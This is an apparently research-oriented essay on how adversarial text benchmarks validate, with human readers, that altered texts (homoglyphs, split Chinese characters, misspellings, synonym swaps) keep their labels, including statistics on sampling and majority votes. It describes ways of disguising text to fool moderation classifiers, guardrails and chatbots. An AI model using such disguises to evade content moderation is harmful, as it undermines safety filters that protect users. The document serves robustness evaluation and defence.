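### What happens when people also label unaltered texts

Two other studies did include unaltered texts, and they came to different results.

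*TextBugger* (2018) reports a test with 500 clean and 500 altered texts from film reviews and Wikipedia comments. The alterations were mostly small misspellings and look-alike characters, with some word substitutions, and all the altered texts had fooled a classifier. Three people labelled each text. Their labels matched the original for 95.5% of the clean texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. In both groups, nearly all the mismatches came from a few ambiguous texts.

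Respondents gave the twelve accented sentences their original label 95.9% of the time on average, which is about the rate *TextBugger* found for unaltered texts. The comparison shows that a few per cent of wrong labels need not come from the alteration, but it doesn't prove that the accents were harmless, because the tasks were different.

In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), graduate students answered yes-or-no questions about 250 passages. A program had replaced words with near-synonyms in two thirds of the passages and left the rest unaltered. Accuracy was 85% on the originals and 74% on the altered passages, and the students' average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. Since the students also got 15% of the originals wrong, the attack probably caused about 11 points of the 26% error rate on altered passages. This estimate is rough because only about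 83 passages were unaltered. Replacing words is also more likely to change the meaning than adding accents to letters.

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger labelling test, but one that included no unaltered texts. Five workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the label as preserved if the median rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label. About 81% of the abusive texts kept their label, compared with about half of the film reviews and climate tweets.

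The twelve attack methods in *TCAB* ranged from single typing errors, such as "amateirish" for "amateurish", to replacing "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which reverses the meaning. The share of labels preserved varied only from 61.1% to 73.9% between methods. If the alterations had caused most of the label changes, that share should have varied more between such different methods. Some of the loss probably came from the rating scale or from texts whose labels people would have disputed even without alterations, but how much is unknown because nobody rated the originals.

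| Study | Main alteration | Unaltered texts given the original label | Altered texts given the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TextBugger* | Misspellings and look-alikes | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* | Near-synonyms | 85% | 74% |
| Boucher and colleagues | Accents | Not tested | 80.4–99.5%, by sentence |
| Asthana and colleagues | Misspellings to word swaps | Not tested | 81% for abuse, about 50% for sentiment |

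### Chinese characters that people recognise out of context

*SinoGlyphBench*, a benchmark from September 2026, provides strong evidence on whether people can read altered text and weaker evidence on whether they give it the original label. It tests whether language models can moderate Chinese posts with visually altered characters. A program either splits a character into its parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口, or replaces the parts with look-alikes from another script, such as the Japanese カロ.

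In the reading test, the two annotators each read 572 altered forms and identified the original character in 99.13% of their 1,144 answers. At least one of them was right about every form. The reported accuracy was 100% for look-alikes from other scripts and 99.08% for split characters. If every form belongs to only one of these types, the percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 were look-alikes, so there is much less evidence for that type.

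The benchmark's builders had checked the substitutions by hand and kept only those from which they could still recover the original. This is sensible for a benchmark of readable text, but the 99.13% therefore mostly confirms that they selected readable text, and does not show how readable altered Chinese is in general.

The annotators had no surrounding text to help them, but they knew that each form stood for one character. In running text, a reader must also work out which shapes belong together. For example, one altered post replaces 她 ("she") with 女也, two ordinary characters meaning "woman" and "also". GPT-5.5 left them as two characters when it tried to recover the post.

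#### Which version did people label?

The benchmark has 980 posts from three existing datasets, each with one of four labels:

- "hostile" for attacks on a social group
- "abusive" for other personal attacks
- "benign"
- "context-dependent" for posts too unclear to judge

The paper reports no labelling of the posts after the benchmark altered them, so its conclusion that the labels still hold is an inference from the recovery test. The annotation guidelines indicate that people labelled the source posts before these alterations. Annotators also marked the words that decided each label, copying them exactly from the source, and the builders needed those markings before they could choose which characters to alter. Some source posts already contained words disguised by their original writers, and the guidelines explain how to label those posts.

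This inference matters because, under the benchmark's guidelines, a post is labeled "benign" if an annotator can recover no harmful meaning from it and sees no clear target or stance. If an alteration had made a hostile post unreadable, the correct label under those guidelines would have been "benign", but the benchmark's label would still be "hostile".

The annotators also often disagreed about the source posts. Two people labelled all 980, and their kappa was 0.333. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

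$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both annotators used the four labels in about the same proportions as the final labels in the benchmark's model tests, $p_e$ would be about 33%, and a kappa of 0.333 would mean they agreed on roughly 56% of the posts. On a subset of 100 posts with a fuller audit, kappa was 0.462. The team later reviewed the disagreements and settled on one label for each post.

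#### How the models did

The builders altered each post in three ways, changing only the words that decide the label, only the background, or both. They compared each model's answer on an altered version with its answer on the source post, using the same instructions and form of input (text or image) for both. The 12 models, which included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 176,916 pairs of answers in total.

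| Part of the post altered | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Correct decisions retained |
|---|---|---|
| Words that decide the label | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Background | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |
| All versions together | 5.0 | 75.7% |

Models also missed harmful posts more often, by 6.1 points, and wrongly flagged other posts more often, by 4.7 points.

Losing 24.3% of correct decisions seems hard to square with a 5.0-point fall in accuracy. The explanation is that models also changed wrong answers to right ones. The results for the four labels, combined in proportion to their frequency, give this breakdown of 100 pairs:

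| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source version right | 38.1 | 12.2 |
| Source version wrong | 7.2 | 42.5 |

Altering a character shouldn't make a post easier to understand, so most of the 7.2 points of gains probably come from posts where a small change can change a model's answer in either direction. Some of the 12.2 points of losses must have the same cause. A second run with harmless changes, such as a different font or slightly reworded instructions, would show how many answers change for reasons unrelated to legibility. The net loss of 5.0 points is less affected by chance, because random gains and losses largely cancel out.

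### What a paired comparison can and cannot remove

Comparing each altered post with its source is a good way to limit the effect of doubtful labels. Suppose the official label is "hostile" but most readers would say "abusive", and a model outputs "abusive" for both versions. Both answers count as wrong, so the pair adds nothing to the loss of accuracy. The retention measure excludes the pair because it counts only posts whose original version the model got right.

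On the source posts, models matched the official label for 89.4% of benign posts but only 51.2% of hostile ones, 29.6% of abusive ones and 5.9% of context-dependent ones. A single accuracy figure would mix these disagreements about labels with the effect of the alterations.

Pairing does not help when the alteration changes the correct label. For example, an alteration might make the name of the targeted group in a hostile post unreadable but leave a general insult legible, so readers would now label the post abusive. If a model outputs "hostile" for the source and "abusive" for the altered post, both answers match readers' labels, but the benchmark records a lost decision because it compares both answers with the source label.

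The larger loss from altering the deciding words doesn't show that models failed to read them either, because human labels would also change most often there. The results on benign posts are ambiguous for another reason. Accuracy on them fell by 11.1 points, but the share labelled hostile or abusive rose by only 5.6 points. Almost all the rest of the drop came from posts labelled "context-dependent", a label some people might also choose for a strangely written post.

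Most of the measured loss is probably still due to the models. People recognised nearly all the altered characters. When both parts of a post contained split characters, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model, retained 98.1% of its correct decisions on text input, compared with 51.9% for Intern-S1-Pro. The altered posts therefore still contained enough information to support the original label in nearly every case that Gemini had classified correctly before the alteration.

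### When people disagree about the original

When people disagree about how to label an unaltered post, their answers form a distribution, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic", rather than a single label that an alteration could preserve. A benchmark builder can keep that distribution or replace it with the majority label.

A hypothetical pair of texts shows the difference:

| | Readers who call the original toxic | Readers who call the altered version toxic | Majority label |
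|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 95% | 55% | Unchanged |
| Text B | 52% | 48% | Changed |

Text A passes a majority test even though 40 readers in 100 no longer see it as toxic, and Text B fails even though almost nobody has changed their mind. Comparing the distributions shows more accurately how each alteration changed readers' judgments.

Small panels make the majority answer even less reliable. Suppose 60% of readers consider a text toxic and the alteration has no effect. If one panel of five labels the original and another labels the altered version, their majorities will differ 43% of the time. If 95% of readers consider the text toxic, the majorities will differ only 0.2% of the time. The sentence about the band is a real example that falls between these two cases. A panel of three readers, each with the same 80.4% chance of ticking "toxic", would call it harmless about one time in ten.

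Several recent works support keeping the full distribution of labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a growing body of research holding that reducing repeated judgements to one majority label can discard meaningful information. In the case study of *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came largely from stable habits of individual annotators and from pairs who consistently agreed or clashed, so it was not just random error around one true answer. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) likewise found that annotators differ in how often they use each label. If disagreement is stable, a majority vote reflects the view of the largest group on the panel, and recruiting different people could change the result.

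There is also evidence for the majority answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models' labels with those of three human coders and found that the models generally agreed more with the coders' majority than with individual coders. Voting makes the result steadier by removing one person's slips, but it also removes a minority's considered view, so better agreement does not prove that the majority was right. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) warns that variation in labels contains both mistakes and real differences of judgement, so a raw distribution is not the truth either.

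Whether a benchmark should use a majority label or the full distribution of human answers depends on its purpose. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes estimating one hidden true label from matching the spread of human answers. A moderation filter has to block a post or leave it up, so it needs a single answer, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to get one. The distribution is better for finding out whether an alteration affects readers, because it shows changes too small to alter the majority. Builders can also compute a majority from the distribution, but they cannot recover the distribution from a majority label. *TaeBench* (2024) used three annotators to judge the toxicity of altered texts and a fourth to settle any disagreement. Users of such labels cannot tell obvious cases from disputed ones unless the individual votes are also published.

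Annotators' stable habits can also distort a comparison between the two versions. If a strict panel labels the originals and a lenient one labels the altered texts, the difference between the panels will look like an effect of the alteration. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which studies a different task, judging whether a statement follows from a text or from a picture, avoids this by having the same annotators judge both forms of each item. Its main results stayed stable when the researchers removed one annotator's pair of judgements at a time. A study of altered characters could also have the same people label both versions, with enough time in between that they don't repeat a remembered answer.

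Each post in *SinoGlyphBench* has only two first-round labels, too few to estimate a distribution, but the builders could still use them to check the results. They could calculate the share of correct decisions retained separately for posts on which the annotators first agreed and posts on which they disagreed. If models retained far fewer decisions on the disputed posts, the overall 75.7% would partly reflect how borderline those posts were, and the figure for the agreed posts would better measure how well models handle altered characters.

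## How do benchmark builders use human readers to accept or reject examples?

A benchmark builder who wants only valid examples can assert that a change is harmless, inspect the altered texts personally, pay readers to check a sample, or pay them to check every item. These options are listed from cheapest to most expensive, and some benchmarks combine them.

### Taking validity for granted

Builders can assert that a change preserves the label without asking any readers, which is reasonable when software has confirmed that the altered text looks exactly like the original. They also do this for visible changes, even in projects that otherwise check carefully. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) altered texts from GLUE, a standard set of English language tests, and had five people judge most of the results. But they did not do this for 1,013 of the 4,978 items in their test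 set, which they considered valid by definition because a program had only added something irrelevant, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". Another 747 items came from templates or from earlier collections of difficult examples, so 35% of the test set did not go through the five-person check.

The assumption is plausible, since a web address doesn't change what a critic thought of a film. Still, Asthana and colleagues later described the benchmark as containing 5,000 human-verified attacks, which overstates how much of it the readers saw.

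### When the researchers are the readers

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* used inspection to choose homoglyphs that looked easy to read. The researchers wanted homework problems that students could read but chatbots would answer wrongly, and they applied their method to 69 text-only problems from a discrete mathematics course. The paper reports no test with students or any other readers.

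Inspection catches obvious failures. After altering nearly every character in one problem, the researchers noticed that it had become difficult for people to read, although chatbots still answered it correctly. But inspection is much worse at catching a single doubtful digit, because the person who chose a substitute for 6 already knows it is meant to be a 6.

One problem asks whether someone with a full 8-gallon jug and empty jugs of 5 and 3 gallons can measure out 4 gallons. The researchers replaced the 8 with a homoglyph of 6 and wrote that any human would read it as 6. Gemini answered as if the jug held 8 gallons. Its answer is an error only if students see a 6, in which case the correct working is different. Suppose a student fills the 5-gallon jug from the large jug, fills the 3-gallon jug from the 5-gallon one, and pours those 3 gallons back into the large jug. The large jug then contains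 the required 4 gallons if it started with 6, but 6 gallons if it started with 8. Since 4 gallons can be measured in both versions, a grader who checks only the conclusion would mark both answers correct.

The researchers also reworded some problems or changed their numbers, and each attempt had 0 to 10 altered characters. A homoglyph can't have caused a wrong answer to a problem with no altered characters. The paper reports no comparison with the reworded problems in ordinary characters, so it is unclear how many other wrong answers came from the rewording.

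A colleague who has not seen the original could provide a better check in a few minutes by reading the altered problem aloud. SinoGlyphBench used a partial version of this check. Its builders inspected the Chinese substitutions themselves and then had two annotators read the altered characters.

### Checking a sample

TCAB, the benchmark by Asthana and colleagues, was too large for people to read in full. It contains about 1.5 million altered texts, all of which had fooled a classifier. For each combination of attack, model and dataset, the researchers drew 30 texts for people to rate, or 15 for long film reviews. Rating these 5,581 texts cost about $3,200, or 57 cents each. At that price, rating the whole benchmark would have cost about $860,000.

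Drawing the same number of texts from each combination is a good way to compare attacks, but the average doesn't represent the whole benchmark. People gave 67.6% of the sampled texts their original label. More than half of the sampled texts were abusive, but film reviews and climate tweets, which kept their labels less often, make up about three quarters of the full benchmark. Weighting each dataset by its size lowers the estimate to about 57%.

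The sample also allows a rough comparison of character changes with word replacements. The figures below are averages of the published results for each attack and dataset. They leave out two attacks that are hard to classify. One mixes both kinds of change, and the paper lists the other as word-level although its examples are misspellings.

| Type of attack | Abusive texts that kept their label | Film reviews and climate tweets that kept their label |
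|---|---|---|
| Four attacks that alter characters | 83% | 55% |
| Six attacks that replace words | 79% | 49% |
| VIPER alone (one of the four) | 83% | 47% |

Character changes preserved labels slightly more often, by roughly 5 percentage points. On abusive texts, VIPER preserved labels about as often as the other character attacks. On long film reviews, however, only 35% of its altered texts kept their label, the lowest rate for any attack on those reviews. That figure comes from at most 45 reviews. Nobody rated the same reviews unaltered, so the low rate may be due as much to the workers' impatience as to the altered characters.

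#### A sample needs harmless texts too

Under the study's median rule, only three of the five workers had to rate an abusive text as toxic for its label to survive.

All the abusive texts in the sample had been toxic before the attack. A careless worker who gave every text the highest score (strongly toxic or strongly positive) would have matched all of their original labels, but only the positive labels among the film reviews. The published results, 81% for abuse and about half for sentiment, look a little like this pattern. This may well be a coincidence, since an insult is hard to hide and a word swap can easily reverse a review. But including a few harmless texts in the abuse sample would have shown whether the workers were distinguishing them from toxic ones.

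#### Letting AI models label and people check

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI models for most of the labelling in *BABELSAFE*, a benchmark of about 51,000 items in 13 language settings. It tests guardrails, which are models that flag unsafe requests to an AI system or unsafe answers from it. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each item against a written safety rule, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four models agreed on whether it was safe or unsafe.

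They then asked people to label 20 items of each of four types in every language, a total of 1,040 items, or about 2% of the benchmark. Ten annotators labeled each item, and on average they agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time.

Annotators also disagree about ordinary text, so 81.6% agreement does not mean that the other 18.4% of labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues tested their own annotators on unaltered texts after training and selecting them, and average accuracy was between 80% and 89% depending on the task. The 81.6% figure is near the low end of that range, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

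Some requests in the benchmark carry added text designed to mislead a guardrail. The models labelled these requests in their altered form, which improves on the usual practice in Unicode benchmarks of keeping the original label. But Zhao and colleagues didn't alter characters, and their procedure could fail if someone used it for homoglyphs. If four of the five models could not read a disguised threat and called it safe, it would enter the benchmark with the label "safe". If only two made that mistake, the threat would be left out of the benchmark, and a human check of the included items could not reveal the omission.

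### What should the readers answer?

The number of examples that human readers accept can depend on how the question is worded. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, criticised earlier studies for asking people whether the original and altered texts were "similar". Two sentences that differ by one word are similar even if that word reverses the meaning. For example, replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" leaves the line very similar but removes the compliment.

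Morris and colleagues instead asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They proposed requiring an average of at least 4. TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two well-known attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, scored only 3.28 and 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

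The researchers then used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. It could replace a word only with a much closer synonym, and the new sentence had to stay closer to the original by a computed measure and pass a grammar check. With these limits, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, and people judged its examples better at preserving meaning. Strict automatic limits also block some good synonyms, so the size of the fall doesn't measure the share of invalid examples. But it shows that the success rate depended strongly on a setting that readers of the original papers could easily overlook.

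The setting even affected which attack looked better. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler also accepted much looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues applied the same limits to both, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded more often. Comparing two Unicode benchmarks with different legibility standards could mislead in the same way, since the one that accepts less readable text will probably report more failures.

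Asking raters whether a change preserves meaning works less well for altered characters than for synonyms, because a rater who has just read "man" can easily see that word in a damaged version that looks like "ban". Morris and colleagues say that misspellings preserve meaning only if readers can correct them. Benchmark builders have to hide the original text to test whether readers can do so.

Preserved meaning doesn't guarantee a preserved label either. In an example from Morris and colleagues, replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the correct answer in a task that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. The most direct check for a classification benchmark is therefore to show annotators only the altered text and ask the same question that annotators answered about the original.

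### Checking every item

Wang and colleagues used automatic filters to remove most of the texts their main attacks produced, then asked that question about each remaining text. Their tasks included judging whether a film review is positive and whether one statement follows from another. Workers on Mechanical Turk first labelled 20 unaltered examples and saw the right answer after each. Only those who got at least 85% right could continue. Between 33 and 70 of the 100 candidates for each task qualified.

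Five qualified workers then labelled each altered text. It entered the benchmark if at least four of them agreed and the majority label matched the original. The workers received texts in batches of ten from the same attack, so they could get used to a particular kind of misspelling. This may have made it easier for them to read than for someone who came across it once.

TextBugger, which uses misspellings and occasional look-alike characters, is the attack in the benchmark most relevant to Unicode. CompAttack combines misspellings with word replacements. Neither is good evidence about invisible characters or letters from other scripts.

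#### How much did the readers reject?

The paper's detailed figures do not support its summary's claim that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Filtering removed an average of 85.8% of successful attacks on SST-2, the film review task, and 87.1% on RTE, one of the tasks about whether a statement follows from a text. But most of these examples were removed before a human read them.

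For the five attacks that alter words or characters, the average loss on SST-2 was 89.6%, made up as follows:

| Reason for rejection | Share of successful attacks |
|---|---|
| The text did not fool all three models used to select examples | 61.5% |
| The attack had altered more than 15% of the words | 16.0% |
| Fewer than four of the five readers agreed | 8.1% |
| The readers agreed on a different label | 3.9% |

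The first reason is unrelated to validity, because a readable insult that fools only one model would fail this test. The two automatic filters left 22.4% of the attacks. Readers then rejected about 53% of those, or 12.0% of all the attacks.

The same calculation for each task shows a large difference between misspellings and word replacements. The last column estimates how many unaltered texts the four-out-of-five rule would reject. If each worker gives the original label with probability $p$, independently of the others, a text passes with probability

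$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p)$$

The estimate uses the workers' average accuracy on unaltered texts for $p$.

| Task | Readers rejected: TextBugger | Readers rejected: three word-replacement attacks | Estimate for unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 22% | 52–65% | 9% |
| RTE (does a statement follow?) | 26% | 57–68% | 15% |
| MNLI (does it follow, contradict or neither?) | 35% | 77–80% | 25% |
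| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 45% | 71–83% | 14% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 54% | 72–76% | 15% |

On every task, readers rejected fewer misspelled texts than texts with replaced words. CompAttack, which used both methods, had rejection rates of 50% to 83%, similar to those for word replacement. On SST-2, about 9 of TextBugger's 22 points might have occurred without any misspelling. This baseline is rough because mistakes tend to cluster on ambiguous texts.

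The rejection rates are also probably higher than they would be for a random set of misspelled texts, because readers saw only examples that had fooled three models, and a text whose label has changed is more likely to fool them. This selection may partly explain the high rates on QQP and QNLI.

#### What filtering did to attack success

The attacks' average success rate fell from 63.5% to 6.5% on SST-2 and from 71.4% to 6.9% on RTE. TextBugger's rate on SST-2 fell from 88.1% to 8.9%. Both the automatic filters and the human check contributed to these drops, so the drops greatly overstate how many attacks people found invalid. If readers had judged all of TextBugger's successful attacks on SST-2 and rejected the same 22%, its success rate would still have been about 69%.

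Wang and colleagues also report that annotators agreed more after filtering. For TextBugger on SST-2, a multi-annotator version of kappa rose from 0.50 to 0.67. Some increase was inevitable, since the rule had deleted the texts on which people disagreed. The rule also raised human accuracy on the filtered texts, which the researchers measured by comparing one random annotator with the majority. When at least four of five annotators must agree, expected accuracy cannot be below 80%, however hard the texts are. Testing the filtered texts on new readers would have provided independent evidence.

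DeBERTa, the best model tested, averaged 60.9% on the finished adversarial version of GLUE, compared with 92.7% on the ordinary GLUE tests. It scored 74.9% on TextBugger's misspellings. Because people had checked these examples, most of its wrong answers on them are probably real errors. But they don't show how often DeBERTa would fail on ordinary misspelled text, because the benchmark contains only misspellings that had already fooled three similar models.

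Few builders can afford to pay for this much reading. A year later, Asthana and colleagues said they took a different approach with TCAB because careful annotation is expensive and produces small datasets. They wanted to identify which attack had produced a text, and the label matters less for that task. They acknowledged that a version with only human-verified attacks would be useful but much more expensive.

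### What a strict filter throws away

A rule that requires nearly all readers to agree removes invalid examples, but it also removes many valid ones. The table gives the chance that a text passes when five random readers label it, depending on the share of the population that would give it the original label. It assumes two possible labels.

| People who give the original label | Passes if at least 3 of 5 readers do | Passes if at least 4 of 5 readers do |
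|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.7% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 33.7% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 8.7% |

A text in the second row keeps its label for four people in five, yet the stricter rule discards it about a quarter of the time. The stricter rule is much better at rejecting texts like those in the last row, whose label has changed for most people. With only five readers, neither rule can reliably both keep texts of the first kind and reject texts of the second.

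Discarding hard texts also lowers the measured failure rate if models find the same texts hard. Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy texts, which 95% of people label as before, and 500 hard texts, for which the figure is 60%. A model fails on 20% of the easy texts and 60% of the hard ones. All 1,000 are valid by majority vote, so the true failure rate is 40%. The four-out-of-five rule keeps about 489 easy texts and 168 hard ones, and the failure rate becomes

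$$\frac{0.2 \times 489 + 0.6 \times 168}{489 + 168} \approx 30\%$$

The filtered benchmark has cleaner labels, but it makes the model look better than it is. A developer who relied on it might not notice how often a moderation filter misses messages that most people can understand with some effort.

Automatic limits can have the same effect before anyone reads the text. Under the 15% limit in *Adversarial GLUE*, a 12-word insult could contain only one altered word. On RTE, this limit removed 42% of TextBugger's successful attacks. People who disguise real messages may alter every important word, and readers can often still understand the message. A benchmark with such a limit therefore can't show how a filter handles heavily disguised text.

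Builders can avoid much of this loss by keeping the rejected texts and each reader's vote on them. Benchmark users could then report separate failure rates for texts where at least four readers chose the original label and texts where only two or three did.

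## How much can a small human study prove?

Most benchmark builders can pay readers to check only a sample of their altered texts. Even if every sampled text keeps its original label, some of the unread texts may be invalid, and the sample size determines how many could be.

### What a perfect result rules out

Suppose a share $v$ of the texts is invalid and the builder draws $n$ of them at random. Each one is valid with probability $1-v$, so the chance that all $n$ are valid is $(1-v)^n$. This chance shrinks as $v$ grows. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of $v$ at which it has fallen to 5%:

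$$(1-v)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Texts checked, all valid | Upper limit on the invalid share | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The true share of invalid texts may well be zero. The limit only means that if the share were larger, a sample with no invalid texts would have been unlikely. A single invalid text raises the limit from 5.8% to 9.1% for a sample of 50 and from 3.0% to 4.7% for a sample of 100.

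The shortcut comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credited it to the statistician Hanley and recommended it to surgeons who report no adverse events. The paper applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Benchmarks have the same problem when they divide a check into small groups. Zhao and colleagues had people label 20 items of each type in each language, so even with a perfect score for one group, up to 13.9% of that group's labels could be wrong.

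A limit of 5.8% is too loose for many comparisons between models. Suppose a builder checks 50 texts from a 1,000-text benchmark and finds them all valid. The benchmark could still contain 50 invalid texts, since 5% is below the limit. If model A fails on 200 of the 1,000 texts and model B on 150, B looks better by 5 percentage points. But A may have failed on all 50 invalid texts and B on none. Each model would then have failed on 150 of the 950 valid texts, and the whole difference would come from the invalid ones. This could happen if the invalid texts were all originally toxic, and A usually labels unreadable strings "not toxic" while B usually labels them "toxic".

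*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects to multiplying these limits together because the pessimism in each one compounds. Suppose a builder tests each of the six assumptions behind label preservation on 50 texts and finds no violation. The combined limit on the invalid share is then 30%. Asking readers to label 50 altered texts tests all six assumptions at once and, again with no violations, gives a limit of 5.8%, so it is the better use of the readers' time.

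### Why more readers do not replace more texts

In Boucher and colleagues' survey of accented sentences, 194 people each judged the same 12 sentences. That makes 2,328 judgements, but only 12 sentences to generalise from.

The published percentages for each sentence show how much this matters. On average, respondents gave the original label 95.9% of the time. If all 2,328 judgements were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points. But the sentences varied from 80.4% to 99.5%, and another 12 might include more like the lowest one. Treating the 12 sentences as the sample gives a margin of about 3.4 points. Even a million respondents would only reduce it to about 3.3. (These margins are rough because one sentence accounts for most of the variation. The researchers also chose the sentences by hand, so strictly speaking no margin of error extends to other texts.)

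The psychologist Herbert Clark raised this problem in 1973. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises his argument that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies, just as people do. A researcher who treats these items as a "fixed effect" assumes that anyone repeating the study would use the same ones, so the result may hold only for those items. To generalise, the researcher has to treat both the people and the items as samples from larger populations.

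Barr and colleagues illustrate this with a 28-day test of two cat foods. It produces 56 measurements of how much a cat ate, but they come from only seven cats. If two of them happen to love one recipe, feeding them again every week does not show what other cats would like.

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found in simulations that tests which account for variation among only people or only items can, in extreme cases, have a false-positive rate at least 10 times the intended one. A test with an intended rate of 5% would then detect a nonexistent effect at least half the time. Clark proposed test statistics that account for both kinds of variation, and researchers now mostly use mixed-effects models, which estimate both in one analysis.

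Researchers in other fields also generalize from too few stimuli. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that most researchers would question a brain-imaging study that compared five people with five others, yet many compare similarly small sets of pictures or words. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments that play recorded calls to primates, warns that testing 40 animals on two recordings supports conclusions about only those two recordings. It recommends using a different recording in each trial.

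*SinoGlyphBench* has the opposite problem. Its recovery test used a good number of altered forms (572) but only two annotators, too few to show how much readers differ. If one reader in ten found split characters very hard to recognise, a test with two readers would include no such readers 81% of the time.

#### One reader each for many texts, or many readers for a few?

Suppose a team can pay for 600 judgements and wants to estimate the average share of readers who keep the original label. It uses $N$ texts with $m$ readers each, so $Nm = 600$. If readers are otherwise alike, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, is

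$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{Nm}}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ measures how much that share varies between texts, and $\sigma_r$ how much the votes on a single text vary. The right-hand term is the same however the team divides the 600 judgements, so the error is smallest when the team uses as many texts as possible. If the average share is 90% and $\sigma_t$ is 15 percentage points, the standard error is 1.2 points for 600 texts with one reader each and 2.2 points for 60 texts with ten readers each.

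Some experiments support this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used paid workers to evaluate explanations of what individual neurons in a network respond to, and found that one or two raters per input worked best for most budgets.

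But Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They simulated ratings based on several real datasets, including social media comments rated for toxicity. Even 5 to 10 responses per item were too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer responses on more items.

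The studies disagree largely because they were trying to measure different things. Homan and colleagues wanted to know which of two models came closer to the human ratings, and they treated the correct answer for each item as a distribution of opinions. A few votes per item can't establish the shape of that distribution, though a team that wants an average over all texts doesn't need to know the shape.

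A validity check lies somewhere in between. It needs enough readers per text to establish the majority label, and any money left after that is better spent on more texts.

### Why a random check does not certify the successful attacks

A random sample can be used to estimate the share of invalid items in the whole benchmark. That share can be much higher among the items the model gets wrong, because a model will usually be marked wrong on a text that no longer supports its original label.

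Suppose 2% of the altered texts are invalid and the model fails on all of those and on 10% of the valid ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 texts, that makes 20 failures on invalid texts and 98 on valid ones. The invalid share of the failures is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.10} = \frac{20}{118} = 17\%$$

A random check of 100 texts would find about two invalid ones, so the builder might reasonably call the benchmark 98% valid even though about one in six of the errors attributed to the model would not be errors.

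This gets worse as models improve. A better model that fails on only 1% of the valid texts has about 10 failures on them, plus the same 20 on invalid texts. Since 67% of its failures now come from invalid texts, its measured failure rate of 3% can hardly fall any further. A human check that was good enough for the models of 2021 may therefore be inadequate for current ones, even if the texts haven't changed.

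Some benchmarks, such as TCAB by Asthana and colleagues, contain only successful attacks. Because of this selection, a reading test on randomly altered texts provides little evidence about the texts in such a benchmark. The test has to use the successful attacks instead.

Only six of the 12 sentences in Boucher and colleagues' human study had fooled the classifier. All six kept their label by majority vote. Even if the researchers had drawn these six at random from all their successful attacks, the upper limit on the invalid share of those attacks would still be 39%.

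Checking failures often takes little work because there are few of them. A benchmark builder with 118 failures can have people read every one. But people also need to read a sample of the texts that the model got "right", since these may include invariance errors, where readers would now give the text a different label but the model still gives the original one.

### What a majority vote hides

If each of five readers is independently right 80% of the time, the chance that at least three of them are right is

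$$0.8^5 + 5(0.8^4)(0.2) + 10(0.8^3)(0.2^2) = 94.2\%$$

A paper that reports only the majority result from five readers will show about 94% accuracy, even though each reader is wrong about one text in five. With 11 readers, the figure rises to 98.8%, although the individual readers are no more accurate. If only 40% of people would be right about a text, adding readers lowers the chance that the majority is right, from 32% with five readers to 25% with 11.

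The majority vote can still decide whether a text is valid, but the individual rate better predicts whether the next person who sees the message will understand it, because that person doesn't have four other readers to outvote a mistake.

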